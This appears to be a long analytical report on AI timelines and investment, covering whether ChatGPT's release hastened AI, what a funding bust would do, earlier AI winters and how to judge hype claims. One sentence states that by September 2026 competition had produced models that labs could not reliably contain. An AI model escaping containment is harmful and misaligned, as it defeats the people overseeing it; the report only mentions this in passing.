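A second argument from 2023 was about Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had published a "playbook" for reducing the risks of AI, which suggested having a successful, careful AI company. A reader objected that such a company makes the race worse, and guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mostly because competition had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.

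Karnofsky called it "a big leap" to conclude that releasing a product some months earlier makes transformative AI arrive earlier by the same number of months. The reader answered that the effects compound, because an earlier product brings in money, chips and staff earlier, and AI then speeds up its own development. On the reader's view, transformative AI would arrive earlier by at least as many months as the product did.

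Karnofsky saw no reason for the gain to exceed those months. If OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, its research would have continued, and the companies already in the field had enough money to work at close to full speed until GPT-4 came out. The new money and staff would still have come, a few months later. Policymakers would also have started paying attention later, which matters to anyone who expects regulation to slow AI down.

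Karnofsky's argument is stronger. If a self-reinforcing process starts three months sooner, it runs only three months ahead, unless the early start also changes how fast it grows. The reader's estimate is also hard to reconcile with the table, where a gain of three to five months requires a permanent rise of at least half in spending across the whole field, which one start-up can hardly have caused by mid-2023.

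A later essay, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, gives no figure. Its author thinks Anthropic's founding and Dario Amodei's earlier work at OpenAI probably shortened timelines significantly. The author thinks the company still shortens them "at least a little", but less than before, because other companies are racing anyway.

### If the boom had started six to 18 months later

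How much later advanced AI would arrive without ChatGPT's release depends on what investors were responding to. Karnofsky described two possibilities. Investment may take time to build after the public gets excited, so a later release would have delayed it. Or investment may depend on how impressive the available models are, in which case ChatGPT's release date hardly mattered as long as GPT-4 came out on schedule. He expected the truth to be somewhere in between.

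OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, so GPT-4 could have started the boom in spring 2023. Competitors were also close to releasing their own models. Meta's LLaMA came out in February 2023 and Anthropic's Claude in March, both within four months of ChatGPT, too soon for either company to have started from nothing. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) nevertheless attributes a wave of competition to ChatGPT's success, including these two models and Google's Gemini in December. Christiano noted in the 2023 exchange that investors were also funding language-model start-ups at billion-dollar valuations.

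Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV. He conceded that the chatbot still had many problems and that people would not have accepted it from Google. Pichai has an obvious interest in making the gap look small. In April 2024, he said that the sudden public interest in AI had surprised Google and that he had expected a different trajectory (Business Insider, 2024). If Google did not foresee the demand, it had less reason to hurry.

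The best evidence for a longer wait is that public perception had already lagged behind what language models could do for more than two years. Outside programmers could use GPT-3 from 2020, but none of them built anything as popular as ChatGPT. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 mainly to programmers too. But GPT-4 was far better than GPT-3, and by then several companies were working on their own chatbots.

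A delay of about six months therefore seems most likely, with roughly a two-in-three chance that a boom would have begun by autumn 2023. An 18-month delay seems to have about a one-in-four chance, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all have had to hold back or misjudge the public. That leaves less than a one-in-ten chance of a much longer delay or no boom at all. These estimates are rough, and someone who thinks ChatGPT's popularity was mostly luck would have reason to give more weight to the long delays.

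A six-month delay to the boom would have delayed AI by less than six months, because progress would have continued in the meantime. Suppose, as in the worked example, that training compute grows fivefold a year with a boom and 2.5-fold without one. Including better methods, total progress is then 0.88 orders of magnitude a year without a boom, about three-quarters of the 1.18 with one. Each month of delay to the boom would therefore set AI back by about a week, or nearly two weeks if methods also improved more slowly without it.

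| Start of the boom | Delay to AI, methods improve at the same rate | Delay to AI, methods improve more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months later | 1.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 18 months later | 4.6 months | 7.8 months |

The figures for a six-month delay may still be too high. Sponsors such as Microsoft could probably have paid for the models of 2024 without a boom, so training compute might have kept growing fivefold a year during the delay. In that case, a boom that began in mid-2023 would have delayed advanced AI by a few weeks at most.

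### Whether a late boom would have caught up

Christiano argued that if people underestimate AI for longer, they react more abruptly once they notice, and spending then grows faster from a lower starting point. He thought this would undo most of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. He also thought that hastening "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" by a week did no major harm, because in 2018 little work to reduce the risks of AI was going on in any given week.

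Investors could have caught up quickly. If GPT-4 had been the first chatbot most people tried, it would have impressed them more than ChatGPT did. Google and Microsoft also had plenty of cash to invest.

Chip makers would have needed longer to catch up because packaging, memory and power supplies take time to expand. The surge in chip sales that Epoch AI found in 2023 shows that the industry can respond quickly, but that growth started from a low base. A chip supply that was six months behind and then tripled every year would have taken two and a half years to catch up with one that grew 2.5-fold a year.

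A boom that started later could catch up with an earlier one once the earlier one slowed. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025) argues that investment in computing power and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. If the limit is what the world economy can afford, the early boom would reach it first and the late boom would keep growing quickly until it reached the same limit, after which spending would be about the same in both cases. ChatGPT's release would then have brought forward the capabilities that arrive before about 2030 and made little difference to later ones, apart from anything researchers had learned in the extra time.

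### If no boom had come at all

A world without any boom is unlikely, but comparing it with the actual one shows what difference the money has made. Research would have continued without the boom. Google DeepMind spent years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, and became central to the company's products only because of the boom. OpenAI already had Microsoft's support. The two worlds might therefore have looked much alike until about the end of 2024, when the leading developers' budgets began to exceed what a patient sponsor would pay.

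The table assumes that the slower world starts to fall behind the trend at the start of 2025. The last column shows how much longer that world would take to reach the level the actual world reaches at the end of 2026. In the last row, budgets stop growing, and compute grows only because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year.

| Without a boom from 2025 | Compute growth a year | Efficiency growth a year | Delay |
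|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets grow more slowly | 2.5× | 3× | 8 months |
| Budgets grow more slowly, and so does efficiency | 2.5× | 1.9× | 1.5 years |
| Budgets stop growing | 1.3× | 3× | 2 years |

Whitfill and colleagues offer the best basis since 2025 for a longer delay, although they did not study a world without the boom. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Compute that grows 2.2-fold a year has half the growth rate of compute that grows fivefold a year, since 2.2 × 2.2 is about 5. After two years on that slower path, starting at the beginning of 2025, a world would have made one year's progress and would need two more years to reach the level the faster path had already reached.

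Under OpenAI's own projection of its computing budget, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that an AI system able to complete a month-long task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The most demanding capabilities are delayed longest because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. The same would apply without a boom, so a delay of a year or two for the capabilities of 2026 could mean a much longer delay for AI that can work dependably for months.

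By design, that model leaves out the possibility that AI takes over the research. If AI speeds up its own development, the table probably understates the delay. By METR's estimates, AI already accounts for around two-fifths of Anthropic's pace, and without paying customers the company would have had weaker coding models and fewer chips to run them on. But the pauses of 2026 take a month or two off the time gained so far, because companies would not yet have needed them without the boom.

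### What the guesses of 2023 missed

Nobody seems to have published a newer figure for the effect of ChatGPT's release, although much has happened that neither Christiano nor Oliver allowed for. Most obviously, the amount of money has changed. They argued over $10 billion, but the largest cloud companies' investment later grew by 70% a year, according to Epoch AI.

The release did not cause the whole increase in spending, but it may have made it start sooner. Christiano suggested during the argument that it would be more reasonable to ask how much spending had moved forward in time, and by how long. If spending grows 70% a year, starting six months earlier means about 30% more spending at every later date. By the method of the first table, that brings advanced AI five to nine weeks closer. Starting 18 months earlier means 2.2 times the spending and brings it three and a half to six months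 closer. Six months is the most likely delay without the release, so the estimated effect is more than Christiano's one to four weeks and just reaches the bottom of Oliver's range.

This calculation is biased towards a large effect because it assumes that none of the growth in cloud spending would have happened without ChatGPT. Cloud companies would have kept building data centres for other customers, and AI developers' budgets had already been rising for years. A fair estimate of the effect of the release alone is one to three months, with a small chance of half a year or more.

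Oliver worried most about the number of companies in the race. He expected AI to be much harder to regulate with both Google and Microsoft committed to it. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors more. By September 2026 the biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, but only after competition among them had produced models they could not reliably contain.

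Neither side discussed how a change in the pace of progress would affect the value of a head start. If effective compute grew twice as fast, at 2.36 orders of magnitude a year, permanently doubling the money would gain less than seven weeks instead of three months. The extra money would buy the same improvement in the models, but a developer without it would make up the difference in half the time.

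## What a fall in investment would do

The estimate that ChatGPT's release brought advanced AI one to three months closer assumes that spending stays higher than it would have been without the release. But if companies spend in 2026 what they would otherwise have spent in 2030, and the returns disappoint, investors may lose patience and provide less money over the next few years than they would have during a slower build-up. The boom would then have brought some capabilities forward and delayed others.

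### How a bust could cancel the gain

In the earlier worked example, effective compute grows by 1.18 orders of magnitude a year with a boom and 0.88 without one. After four years, the boom world is 1.2 orders of magnitude ahead. If investors then lose confidence and budgets stop growing, its effective compute still grows by 0.59 orders of magnitude a year, because chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year and algorithmic efficiency triples. The world without a boom, still growing at 0.88, catches up about four years later.

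| After a four-year boom | Yearly gain in the boom world | Time until the steadier world catches up |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets stop growing | 0.59 | 4.2 years |
| Budgets halve, then stay level | 0.59 | 3.2 years |
| Budgets stop growing, and efficiency growth slows to 1.9× | 0.39 | 2.5 years |

If budgets halve, developers need about six months of cheaper chips and better methods just to match their largest earlier training runs.

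The boom still brings forward any capability that arrives before the steadier world catches up. Capabilities after that point arrive later than they would have in the steadier world, and the delay grows for as long as money stays scarce. The example favors the steadier world by assuming that its investors never lose confidence.

### From a cancelled order to a missing experiment

A bust would probably start with the companies that depend most on borrowing. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nscale, rent out AI chips and buy them largely with debt, long before the chips bring in any revenue. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) quotes an analyst at the consultancy GlobalData who warns that neoclouds may be unable to deliver what customers have ordered if lenders pull back. In 2026, Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion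 to Lambda, another neocloud. A neocloud's failure could therefore leave a laboratory short of computing power even if the laboratory had plenty of money.

Customers can pull out too. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft cancelled a British data-centre project with Nscale in October. The first cancellations would do little harm to AI as a whole, because other buyers are waiting. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, the rating agency Moody's found that customers had already reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers can make in 2027 and 2028. Once there were no more buyers waiting, manufacturers would postpone new production lines. These take years to build, so supply could stay short long after demand recovered.

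OpenAI would be more exposed than its main rivals. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade and says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. Even if it spent all of that on computing, it would need about $155 billion more a year for four years, three times its present revenue, before paying any staff.

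Anthropic's customers, by contrast, covered about 96% of its operating costs in the first nine months of 2026, and the company raised at least $81 billion by selling shares in November. Google can also draw on profits from its other businesses.

A laboratory that ran short of money would probably cut research before it cut services to customers, because research may never bring in revenue and customers already do. If it split its computing power equally between the two and had to give up a fifth of the total, taking all of it from research would leave research with two-fifths less computing power.

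Existing chips would keep working. Creditors of a bankrupt neocloud would sell or rent out its hardware, and cheaper computing would help universities and smaller companies. But at the usual rate of improvement, a dollar spent on new chips buys 3.7 times as much computing power after five years. Sözcü's *Yapay zeka balonunda büyük temizlik* reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will not recover their investment before the current chips become outdated. It also reports Elon Musk's warning that processors will sit idle in data centres that neoclouds cannot afford to finish. Musk's company SpaceX competes with neoclouds, but he is right that chips are useless to researchers without power.

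Losing researchers could be harder to reverse. Lower pay would at first let a laboratory hire more people with the same budget. But some experienced researchers would leave the field, and students who began doctorates because of ChatGPT would start looking for work in about 2028, perhaps during the bust. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, the equipment maker Lucent shed more than three-quarters of its workforce through layoffs, sales and spin-offs. Its research arm, Bell Labs, where scientists had invented the transistor, never regained its former importance.

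### What earlier busts did to the technology

AI has already had two long periods of scarce funding, known as AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not produced the major results its researchers had promised. One reason was that methods that worked on toy problems failed on real ones, where the number of possibilities grew too quickly. Britain then ended support for AI research at all but a few universities, and American military funders cut back too.

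The second winter came after a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. But expert systems were expensive to keep up to date and often failed on unfamiliar cases. In 1987 the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, as cheaper general-purpose machines could do the same work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build computers that could reason, ended in 1992 after ten years and more than $400 million, with many of its goals unmet.

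The table compares the two winters with Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com and telecoms crash. The historical figures are approximate.

| Bust | Losses to funders or investors | What happened to the technology |
|---|---|---|
| First AI winter, 1970s | Agencies cut grants, including one of $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University | Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and IBM developed statistical speech recognition |
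| Second AI winter, from the late 1980s | A $500 million market for specialised computers collapsed | Neural networks learned to read handwritten digits by 1989 |
| Railway mania, 1840s | Railway shares lost two-thirds of their value by 1850 | Britain's network grew from 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850 |
| Dot-com and telecoms crash, 2000–2002 | The Nasdaq share index fell 78% | Internet traffic kept growing rapidly |

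The work that later mattered most continued through the second winter. Researchers introduced the LSTM, the main language-model design before the Transformer, in 1997, when few investors were interested in AI. They could do this because their networks were small and cheap to train. Today's developers need far more computing power to test their ideas, so a similar shortage of money would do more damage now. It is hard to tell how much the second winter delayed neural networks, because their progress also depended on faster chips, which the computer-games industry largely paid for.

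AI companies also sell far more than they did in the 1980s. Anthropic's revenue of $33 billion in nine months is many times larger than the whole market for specialised AI computers that collapsed in 1987. But expert systems were useful too, and customers still gave up on many of them because they cost too much to maintain and failed on unfamiliar cases. Customers could also give up on AI agents if they prove unreliable in ordinary work.

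Railway investors lost money because companies planned more lines than passengers and freight could pay for. Parliament passed more than 260 railway Acts in 1846, and companies never built about a third of the mileage it authorised during the mania. The lines they did build carried trains for decades. AI chips will be out of date within a few years, so a bust would waste much more of what investors had paid for. Buildings and grid connections would last longer, and companies could use them for new chips after a recovery.

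The telecoms crash is the closest comparison. Telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable and were using only a small percentage of its capacity when the money ran out. WorldCom, which had more than $100 billion in assets, went bankrupt in 2002. The spare cable later made online video and cloud computing cheaper. AI companies, by contrast, have been short of computing power. An analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) considers this the main difference from the dot-com era.

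The financing looks more like that of the telecoms boom, when equipment makers lent money to their own customers. Chip makers now invest in neoclouds that buy their chips. The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* cites a European Central Bank warning about such circular links. When a supplier funds some of its customers' purchases, the orders may disappear along with the funding. The present boom is also larger relative to the economy. According to figures from the brokerage Jefferies, cited by NDTV Profit, American investment in software and information processing was 5.35% of GDP in September 2026, above the previous peak of 4.46% in December 2000.

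### Markets and credit in autumn 2026

The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell. Singh reports in *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* that the index lost 6.7% over October, its worst month since March 2025, and that Alphabet's shares fell 13% in one day after its quarterly results.

Investors were worried about free cash flow, the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure. Amazon's was close to minus $35 billion for the quarter, down from $430 million a year earlier. Alphabet's was about minus $9 billion and Meta's was also negative, while Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, these four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than twice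 as much as a year earlier and $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in.

Prices fell further in November. Voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres, and two days later technology shares had their worst sell-off since the pandemic, according to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026). CNA's *AI stock rout deepens but damage is limited by afternoon bounce* reports that the Nasdaq-100 was briefly 20% below its record on 25 November. An index of chip makers had lost more than 43% since June. Analysts quoted in The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) blamed much of the fall on higher interest rates and doubts about how companies would pay for the build-out.

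Share prices can recover quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 in November. They traded as low as $73.85 within a week, but by 3 December they were 45% above the sale price. The next day, after the news of OpenAI's flat revenue, South Korea's main share index fell 5.2%, according to NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*.

Credit matters more to construction, because borrowers need new loans to keep building. At the end of October, insuring Broadcom's debt against default for five years cost a record 1.75% of the insured amount a year. The yield on CoreWeave bonds due in 2031 rose to almost 18% in late November. A neocloud that borrowed at that rate to buy chips would owe nearly a fifth of their purchase price in interest each year, while the chips lost value.

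The biggest cloud companies can still borrow on much better terms, and they have not cut their investment plans. Jefferies reports forecasts that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta will invest more than $1.04 trillion in 2027, although its strategist thinks the investment cycle may end sooner than expected. Moody's expects demand for computing to hold up in 2027 but says that more expensive funding could eventually restrain spending. In mid-2026 the four companies and Oracle had about $770 billion of adjusted debt and $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which is not included in the debt figure. These commitments make sudden cuts difficult and would make a fall in revenue more damaging.

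Investors increasingly expect cuts. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers thought at least one large cloud company would announce lower capital spending within six months. Among customers, none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies intended to reduce their AI budgets, but that survey ran between May and July, before the market fell.

Cloud companies' shareholders may also welcome cuts. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that when the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development in September, Nvidia's shares fell while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. The cloud companies could profit by spending less, but Nvidia needs them to keep buying.

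By early December, investors had lost a great deal of money, but the largest companies were still buying chips. *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists several earlier false alarms since ChatGPT's release, including the DeepSeek shock of early 2025, after which shares rose to new records. In late 2026, however, more of the construction depends on debt, and borrowing has become more expensive.

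### A slowdown without a crash

Investment could also stop growing without a crash. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports a projection that the five largest American cloud companies will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, which would mean no growth after 2027. *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Read) gives a similar forecast from the bank UBS, which expected growth of 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028.

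If spending stayed level, the world's stock of AI chips would keep growing, but much more slowly. Data-centre construction is also running late. Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only about 60% of the American data-centre capacity planned for 2027 will open on schedule.

The rule from Whitfill and colleagues that time horizons grow in proportion to compute comes from adding up the effects of larger training runs and more experiments. Once progress has settled into a steady pace,

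growth of time horizon = *s* × (growth of training compute + (λ/β) × growth of experimental compute)

where each growth rate is the yearly change in the logarithm. The ratio λ/β, familiar from the research production function, measures how much extra experiments improve methods. The researchers estimate *s* at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. The rule holds if training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

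If a spending freeze slowed compute growth from fivefold to 1.3-fold a year, time horizons would be expected to grow at about a sixth of their previous rate. A doubling that used to take four months would then take about two years.

The paper's scenario is milder, because OpenAI projected rapid growth until about 2028. It delays AI that completes week-long tasks half the time by about two years, compared with the delays of four and seven years for month-long tasks described earlier.

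The results barely change if the model includes researchers as well as chips. Halving the growth of compute then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Diminishing returns matter much more, since the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven if the model allows for the shrinking gains seen among the largest AI models.

The paper's dates are already too late because it assumed that time horizons double about every seven months, while recent estimates are close to four. Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours by early 2026. At the faster pace, the 50% time horizon would reach a working month, about 167 hours, by mid-2027, so a slowdown that began in 2028 would not delay that milestone. It could still delay AI doing the same tasks more reliably. METR's tasks are also easier to judge than most real work.

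The philosopher Toby Ord expects an appreciable slowdown even sooner, from 2027. Like Popst, he thinks developers cannot afford to repeat their early increases in reinforcement learning. He also considers reinforcement learning a poor use of compute. From OpenAI's published charts, he estimated that using about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning produced the same gain as using 100 times as much compute per answer.

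If Ord is right, each further improvement will need a larger share of investors' money just when money is getting harder to raise. The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, but his forecast only starts in 2027. A better training method would weaken his argument, since his estimates describe the methods developers used in 2024 and 2025.

### Progress with less new money

Lower costs could keep AI improving through a bust. In the earlier example, progress continues at half the boom's pace even with frozen budgets, because methods and chips keep getting better. Chip rental prices would probably fall too. If they halved, laboratories could use twice as many chips for the same money, which would add about three months of progress at the boom's pace.

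A technical advance can set off a fall in investment. In 2026 Google researchers announced TurboQuant, a way to run models with much less memory, and shares in memory makers dropped. Shares fell again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model, Kimi K3. A bust that began this way would harm AI less than one caused by disappointed customers, because laboratories could do more with the chips they already had.

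AI that does research, which METR credits with most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, could also make up for some of the lost investment. In the formula Tadepalli uses, doubling effective research labour while R&D compute stays level makes progress 1.46 times as fast. If that applies to algorithmic efficiency, progress under frozen budgets would still be about 70% as fast as during the boom. The estimate is optimistic for a laboratory in financial trouble, because the AIs doing the research also need chips, which the laboratory could otherwise use to serve paying customers.

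The effect could also be larger, but Whitfill and colleagues' model deliberately leaves out this possibility. If AI could find better methods without many more experiments, progress might continue or even speed up on existing chips, and the model's projected delays would be far too long. But with the values used earlier for the research production function, this process fades without new chips.

The investment strategist Ed Yardeni told clients in October that tighter limits on money, power and construction were "healthy for the durability of the AI boom", because investors who have to choose more carefully are less likely to overbuild. The worked example partly supports him, since steady growth eventually overtakes a boom that ends in a long freeze.

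## How to tell realistic expectations from hype

People who argue about AI in public often treat evidence about one thing as evidence about another. They cite a record test score as a reason to expect profits, or a fall in share prices like that of autumn 2026 as a sign that research has stalled.

"Hype" is a vague word. *Beyond the AI Hype*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reviews how people use it. Some mean overpriced start-ups, others mean companies that use the AI label when AI is not central to their work, and others mean any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. The last meaning is the most useful here because it also covers unsupported claims that AI is failing.

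### A procedure

Six steps, taken in order, catch most of the common mistakes.

1. Decide whether the claim is about capability, use, profit or share price.
2. Make the claim specific enough that some result could prove it wrong. It needs a system, a task, a standard of success and a date. "AI will transform medicine" can never fail, but "by the end of 2028 a hospital will let AI read mammograms without a radiologist" can.
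3. Ask who gains if people believe it. An interest doesn't make a claim false, but it suggests which figures to check.
4. Find a like-for-like measurement, in which nothing differs except the thing the claim is about.
5. Compare the claim with the record of similar ones, from the same people or about the same kind of technology.
6. State what would change your mind, before the result comes in.

Many people take only the third step, which is a mistake because nearly everyone who knows enough to make a detailed claim about AI has some stake in it.

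### Two scores for one model

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games described earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 99.9% for the new model, compared with 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

This claim about capability names a test but omits the conditions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two set-ups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it choose which notes to carry forward. The other uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's features, but the rivals' scores come from the standard set-up.

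| Model and games | Standard set-up | With the developer's features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, non-public games | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, non-public games | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, non-public games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. Sol has no published score on the non-public games with OpenAI's features. If those features helped there as much as they did on the public games, Sol would score about 22%, compared with Astra's 99.9%. Astra is a large improvement either way, but the mismatched table exaggerated it.

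OpenAI has a reasonable argument for its own settings. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the standard set-up deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. ChatGPT does neither. But ARC Prize wants equal conditions for all developers, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with them.

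The standard set-up is better for comparing models, while the one with OpenAI's features switched on shows more of what a customer can get done. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, so memory evidently mattered more than extra reasoning.

OpenAI benefits from the larger number, and it had made a similar comparison before. In July, according to The Decoder, it compared Sol's 38.3% with the extra features to Opus 5's 30.2% without them. The footnotes to its tables are therefore worth reading. TNW also reports that software built by Nvidia raised Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, so Astra is not the only model to achieve a near-perfect result.

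The claim that the score shows AGI has arrived is much weaker because, as ARC Prize notes, the games have fixed rules and definite goals. On a broader index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9 in OpenAI's own table, although the firm has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks. A gain on long, open-ended work similar in size to the one on the games, with the same set-up for every model, would be a good reason to reconsider.

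### The 95% of company pilots that failed

In August, *Fortune* reported that only about 5% of companies' generative AI pilots led to rapid revenue growth (Estrada, 2025). The finding came from *The GenAI Divide* (MIT NANDA, 2025), a report by a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that develops ways for AI agents to work together. It spread as "95% of AI pilots fail" and, according to Fortune (2025), spooked investors.

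The 95% figure concerns use and profit, though people cited it as evidence that the models were not good enough. MIT NANDA found that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI systems built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production. Wiblin (2026) objects that most of the organisations in the 95% had never run a pilot. Of those that had, a quarter (5% out of 20%) succeeded. This is a share of organisations, and the share of pilots that succeeded may differ because one company can run several.

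The standard of success was also demanding, since users or executives had to report "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L impact", where P&L means profit and loss. A pilot that saved a little time, or only broke even, would not count. Wiblin overstates the result when he says that a quarter of custom applications "rapidly turn a profit", because productivity gains alone could meet the standard.

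The sample was too small for either figure to mean much. Estrada's article mentions 150 interviews, but MIT NANDA describes a sample of 52 organisations, so the 5% probably stands for about three of them. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16% of all organisations. Only about ten in the sample ran a pilot, so the success rate among all organisations that run one could be from 7% to 65%. MIT NANDA calls the figures only "directionally accurate". Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) quotes Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, who found no further support in the report for the 95% claim.

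MIT NANDA found much wider use of general chatbots. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed them, and workers at more than 90% used personal AI tools for their jobs. The report attributes the failures of custom systems to a "learning gap", mostly meaning that the software did not remember feedback or adapt to how people worked. Fortune nearly reversed this meaning by describing the gap as people's failure to understand the tools.

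The report recommends agent frameworks, including NANDA, as the remedy. Wiblin says all four authors were developing or selling such technology. He has a stake too, because he works for 80,000 Hours, which advises people to prepare for powerful AI within a few years.

Similar surveys disagree widely. Romero (2025), in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*, notes that ten weeks later a Wharton report found positive returns at 75% of enterprises. Fortune cites a third survey, by S&P Global, which found that companies had abandoned 42% of their pilots. These surveys define success differently. A study that followed the same few hundred pilots for two years, and compared their costs and output with those of similar teams without AI, would be more useful than all three.

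### Far more code and slightly more software

Programmers who adopt AI write much more code, and some people measure productivity by that increase. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in the later year may have used it privately.

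The table shows developers' output after they adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for other developers to check changes before they are added to the main program.

| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
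| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and his colleagues also examined four large application marketplaces. The number of new applications rose, but the total use of new applications in the first three months after launch did not increase.

The explanation the researchers favour is that people still have to do the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code and human effort have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, one stage of production follows

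output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

where everything starts at 1. If the amount of code doubles while human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even with unlimited code it rises by only 26%. A real project passes through several such stages, and each one shrinks the gain from the stage before.

Quoting lines of code greatly overstates what AI has added. But the results don't support calling AI coding useless either, since a 30% rise in releases is large by the standards of most new tools. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which many programmers work on.

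Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools, supplied some of the data, so independent results matter, and those are mixed. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI tools made experienced developers 19% slower, as well as other studies that found gains of 35 to 40%.

Companies have also begun to relieve the bottleneck by automating the checks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that gave its staff a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company accepted AI-written changes as often as others, but that is weak evidence of quality because the reviewers changed too. The gap will prove to be a delay if releases and use catch up with code over the next few years, but if errors rise instead, much of the extra code was not worth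 writing.

### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, companies use AI to speed up their research, AI becomes better than the best human programmers in March 2027, and it far surpasses people at almost everything by the end of that year. Critics called it science fiction, but its claims about capability are far more specific than most. For example, it predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best models that summer scored about 75%.

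Early in 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and concluded that the measurable ones had come true at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the others were on schedule. At that pace, the 23 months from publication to the superhuman programmer become 35, which moves that event to March 2028. This calculation is crude because the scenario expects progress to accelerate.

The project gains attention and donations if people take the scenario seriously, and it graded its own work, so an outside grader might have been stricter. But it did publish an unflattering result. Kokotajlo also has a good record, since he anticipated much of the chatbot boom in a 2021 forecast. His median forecast for AGI when *AI 2027* came out was 2028, so he considered the scenario somewhat faster than the most likely outcome.

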